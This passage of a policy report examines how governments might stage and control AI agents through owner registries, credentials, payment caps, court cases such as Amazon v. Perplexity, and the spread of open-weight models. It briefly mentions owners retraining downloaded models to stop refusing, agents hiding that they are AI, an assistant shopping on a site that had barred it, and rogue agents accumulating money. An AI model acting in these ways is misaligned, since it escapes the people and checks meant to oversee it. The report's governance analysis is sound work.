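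Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme that works like car number plates. An agent's owner registers with a third party, which gives the agent an identifier that doesn't reveal the owner's name. A shop can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent may do and who authorised it. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the owner through a legal process. Checks would be stricter for riskier actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. The scheme could start without new legislation, because much of it relies on existing standards.

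A registry of every agent's owner could also be used for surveillance. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design that splits this information between two bodies. The Ministry of Public Security holds the link between a person and a reference number, and a separate body holds the link between that number and the agent. The agent can prove that it is linked to a verified person without carrying the person's name. This protects users from shops and from either body acting alone, but not from a government that can order both to cooperate.

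A shop can know who owns an agent without knowing whether the agent works well. Banks have begun to discuss "know-your-agent" checks, modelled on their checks on customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity and authority from evidence of its reliability. A credential for a release schedule would need to combine all three.

For the purchasing agent, the credential might read "version 14, regional stage, no credit, expires 31 March". The agent would sign each order with a secret key. The seller's checkout would verify the signature, check the registry to confirm that the credential was still valid, and refuse any purchase on credit. The bank would check the monthly total. If the cap applied to the customer, a thousand copies of the agent would share the same €2,000. Version 15 would need a new credential.

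Parts of such a system exist, but they don't yet work together well. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys technical standards for agents' credentials and the argument that every credential also needs a registry and a named owner. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on agents' identity and authorisation. Many companies issue identifiers in their own formats, so a small shop might have to support several.

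A more basic problem is that a missing credential doesn't identify a visitor as an agent, because people don't carry one either. A shop would have to make every visitor prove that they are human, or let unregistered agents through along with the people. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that such proof would create friction. Rewarding registration may work better. If registered agents got a faster checkout and automatic refunds for mistaken orders, many owners would probably register them voluntarily. Developers have had little reason to register their agents so far, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI.

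### When a website says no

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how little control a website may have over an agent that does not identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, without the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

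Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main American law against computer hacking, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The federal appeals court for the western states lifted that order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) found that Amazon would probably lose on this point because the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers. The law punishes a person who gains access without permission, the assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that Amazon asked the court again to block Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and lost in September.

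Smith's narrow decision left open whether Perplexity might owe compensation for harm its assistant causes, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the site. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an agent that runs on its developer's own servers and contacts a shop directly might get a different result. Two purchasing agents that behave identically could therefore have different legal positions because one runs on the customer's laptop and the other on its developer's servers.

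Websites can still block agents technically or forbid them in their terms of service, and courts can enforce those terms. Ropes & Gray describes an earlier case in which a company copied LinkedIn's public pages. LinkedIn lost its appeal under the hacking law, but a court later found a breach of contract, and LinkedIn won $500,000 and a permanent ban on the copying.

A government could require agents to declare themselves, which would spare websites much of this litigation. It should be more careful about letting websites decide which declared agents to admit. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to keep out a competitor's agent, even a safe one. Under the invented timetable, an enrolled seller could be required to accept any agent at the right stage unless the seller had evidence of fraud or repeated mistakes.

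### Models anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, change it, and remove its safeguards. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so it can't move them back to an earlier stage.

As of December 2026, the best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released its downloadable model, Ergo, on 1 December. It passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much to run.

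This lag limits how long confinement at the model can work. If the lag is six months and a stage lasts two years, for the last 18 months anyone could run an unconfined agent as capable as those the regulator confined at the start. A six-month delay may still help defenders against dangerous abilities, but it may not help with a task like buying screws, since a downloadable model is probably good enough already.

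The hardware needed to run large models restores some control. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who want to run such a model will rent computers, so a cloud provider could ask them for the agent's registration. But smaller models run on a laptop, and providers in other countries may not ask.

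Payment and access checks work the same way for every model. A bank can refuse to lend to an agent without knowing whether it runs on Claude, Ergo or something its owner modified at home. The bank could issue a separate card number for agents, with the cap attached. Some customers would give their agents their ordinary card instead, so the bank would also need to discourage that, for example by refunding mistaken orders only on the agents' card.

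Hadfield and colleagues want to limit agents' access to payments, mainly to stop rogue agents from accumulating money. They also warn that overly strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which lack identity checks and reversible payments. They suggest training models to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human explicitly asks for them. That would help with the large closed models, but the owner of a downloaded model could train it to stop refusing. A purchasing agent would have less opportunity to get around the limits this way, because few sellers of sealant accept cryptocurrency.

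### Taking back access people already have

Tens of millions of people already use agents, so a rule confining all agents would have to take away something they already have. The closest case began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the wider arrangement as licensing in practice.

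The government could do this quickly because it dealt with one company, and customers used the models through servers, where access could be cut off immediately. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, but a rule confining every agent would leave them no substitute. If 35 million people, roughly the number using OpenAI's workplace and coding agents, each saved one hour a week worth €20, a 19-day withdrawal would cost them €1.9 billion, and a year-long one about €36 billion.

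Confining only what agents can't yet do would be much less burdensome. According to Osmonbekov, the research firm PitchBook estimates that agents do only about 1 percent of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them today. One of its analysts thinks agents can't participate fully in online commerce because payments and liability remain unsolved. A regulator could therefore leave today's agents free to search, draft and fill shopping baskets, and start with limits on borrowing, signing long contracts or hiring other agents.

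Such a rule should list permissions rather than abilities. Developers and regulators could argue for months over whether a model's improved negotiating counts as a new ability. It is easier to decide whether an agent may sign a loan agreement, and the lender can enforce that decision. However, this approach would not address existing harms, such as deleted inboxes.

The regulator could also begin with organisations that already need a licence, such as hospitals, banks and insurers. A hospital keeps records, undergoes inspections and can lose its licence, so it is far easier to check than a household. But staff might still paste a patient's notes into an agent on their own phones. Offering staff an approved agent would probably prevent more of this than only banning unapproved ones.

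### What governments do now

| Government | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Stages | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, administration | Official access to top models before release | Voluntary | None in the order itself | Up to 30 days before release |
| United States, Congress | Three proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models | None is law | Approval before release in one bill | Most of one draft would start after 18 months |
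| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Gradual rollout, at each organisation's own pace | None |
| China | Security reviews and filing for many public AI services, and labels on AI-made content | Binding | A check before launch | Starting dates of the rules only |
| United Kingdom | "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI | Proposed | None announced | Talks during its 2027 presidency of the G20 |

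The American order of June 2026 explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. Even so, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which resembles the first stage of a scheduled release. Developers and customers can't plan around such requests as they could around a published schedule. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check what evidence leads to a wider release.

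Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to an evidence gate because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see more than any website or bank. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an injured shop would not have to rely on holding the user responsible. However, all three bills focus on the most advanced models, and a simple agent built on an older one could still empty a shop's shelves.

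Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is closer to confinement. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data, keep people accountable, and widen use gradually while monitoring the results. Each organisation decides when to widen use, so one hospital's trial might last a month and another's a year. China's rules have more legal force but mostly concern services and content. Tying an agent to a verified person was still voluntary there when *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* appeared in July 2026.

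Britain's proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The government indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. None of these measures sets dates for giving agents wider permissions. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed schedule, but its dates mark when duties begin.

### Would agents move to the country with the loosest rules?

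Online agents can serve customers from almost anywhere, so a country that confines them may lose developers to one that doesn't. Some governments are already trying to attract these developers. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law for companies that humans own and AI agents run, and that Delaware, where many American companies register, introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. *How to Count AIs* supports such companies because each would have property and an identifiable human owner. But an owner could put very little money in the company and leave it, rather than themselves, liable for any harm.

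How easily developers could avoid the rule by moving abroad depends on whom it covers. In the earlier example, a compulsory trial cost a developer €2 million plus €12 million in lost earnings over a year. Moving would save the full €14 million if the rule applied only to developers based in the country, but it would save nothing on sales to customers there if the rule applied to any agent serving them. Those customers, most of the shops and the banks would remain in the country, and parcels would still need a local delivery address.

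Imported services are harder to regulate. A foreign accountant could use unconfined agents to do a local company's books and charge half the local price. The local accountant would lose work, and an agent the regulator had never tested would still handle the company's records. Extending the rule to imported services would mean checking how foreign firms do their work, which few regulators could manage.

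If its neighbours release purchasing agents a year earlier, a cautious country can study the complaints there and avoid some of the mistakes. The evidence won't transfer perfectly, since shops, fraud and consumer law differ between countries. And if every country waits for another to go first, none will have evidence to learn from. Countries could run different trials and exchange the records, with one testing subscriptions, for example, while another tests credit.

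Countries face incentives similar to those of the ten firms that all opened early, except that no regulator can fine a country. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this partly by restricting members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. Governments with a common release schedule could similarly require their banks and payment networks to accept only agents that a recognised registry had admitted to the right stage. That could bring in countries whose developers want to sell shopping agents abroad. It would do little to persuade a government that wanted agents for its own army or intelligence services, because those agents don't need access to other countries' payment networks.
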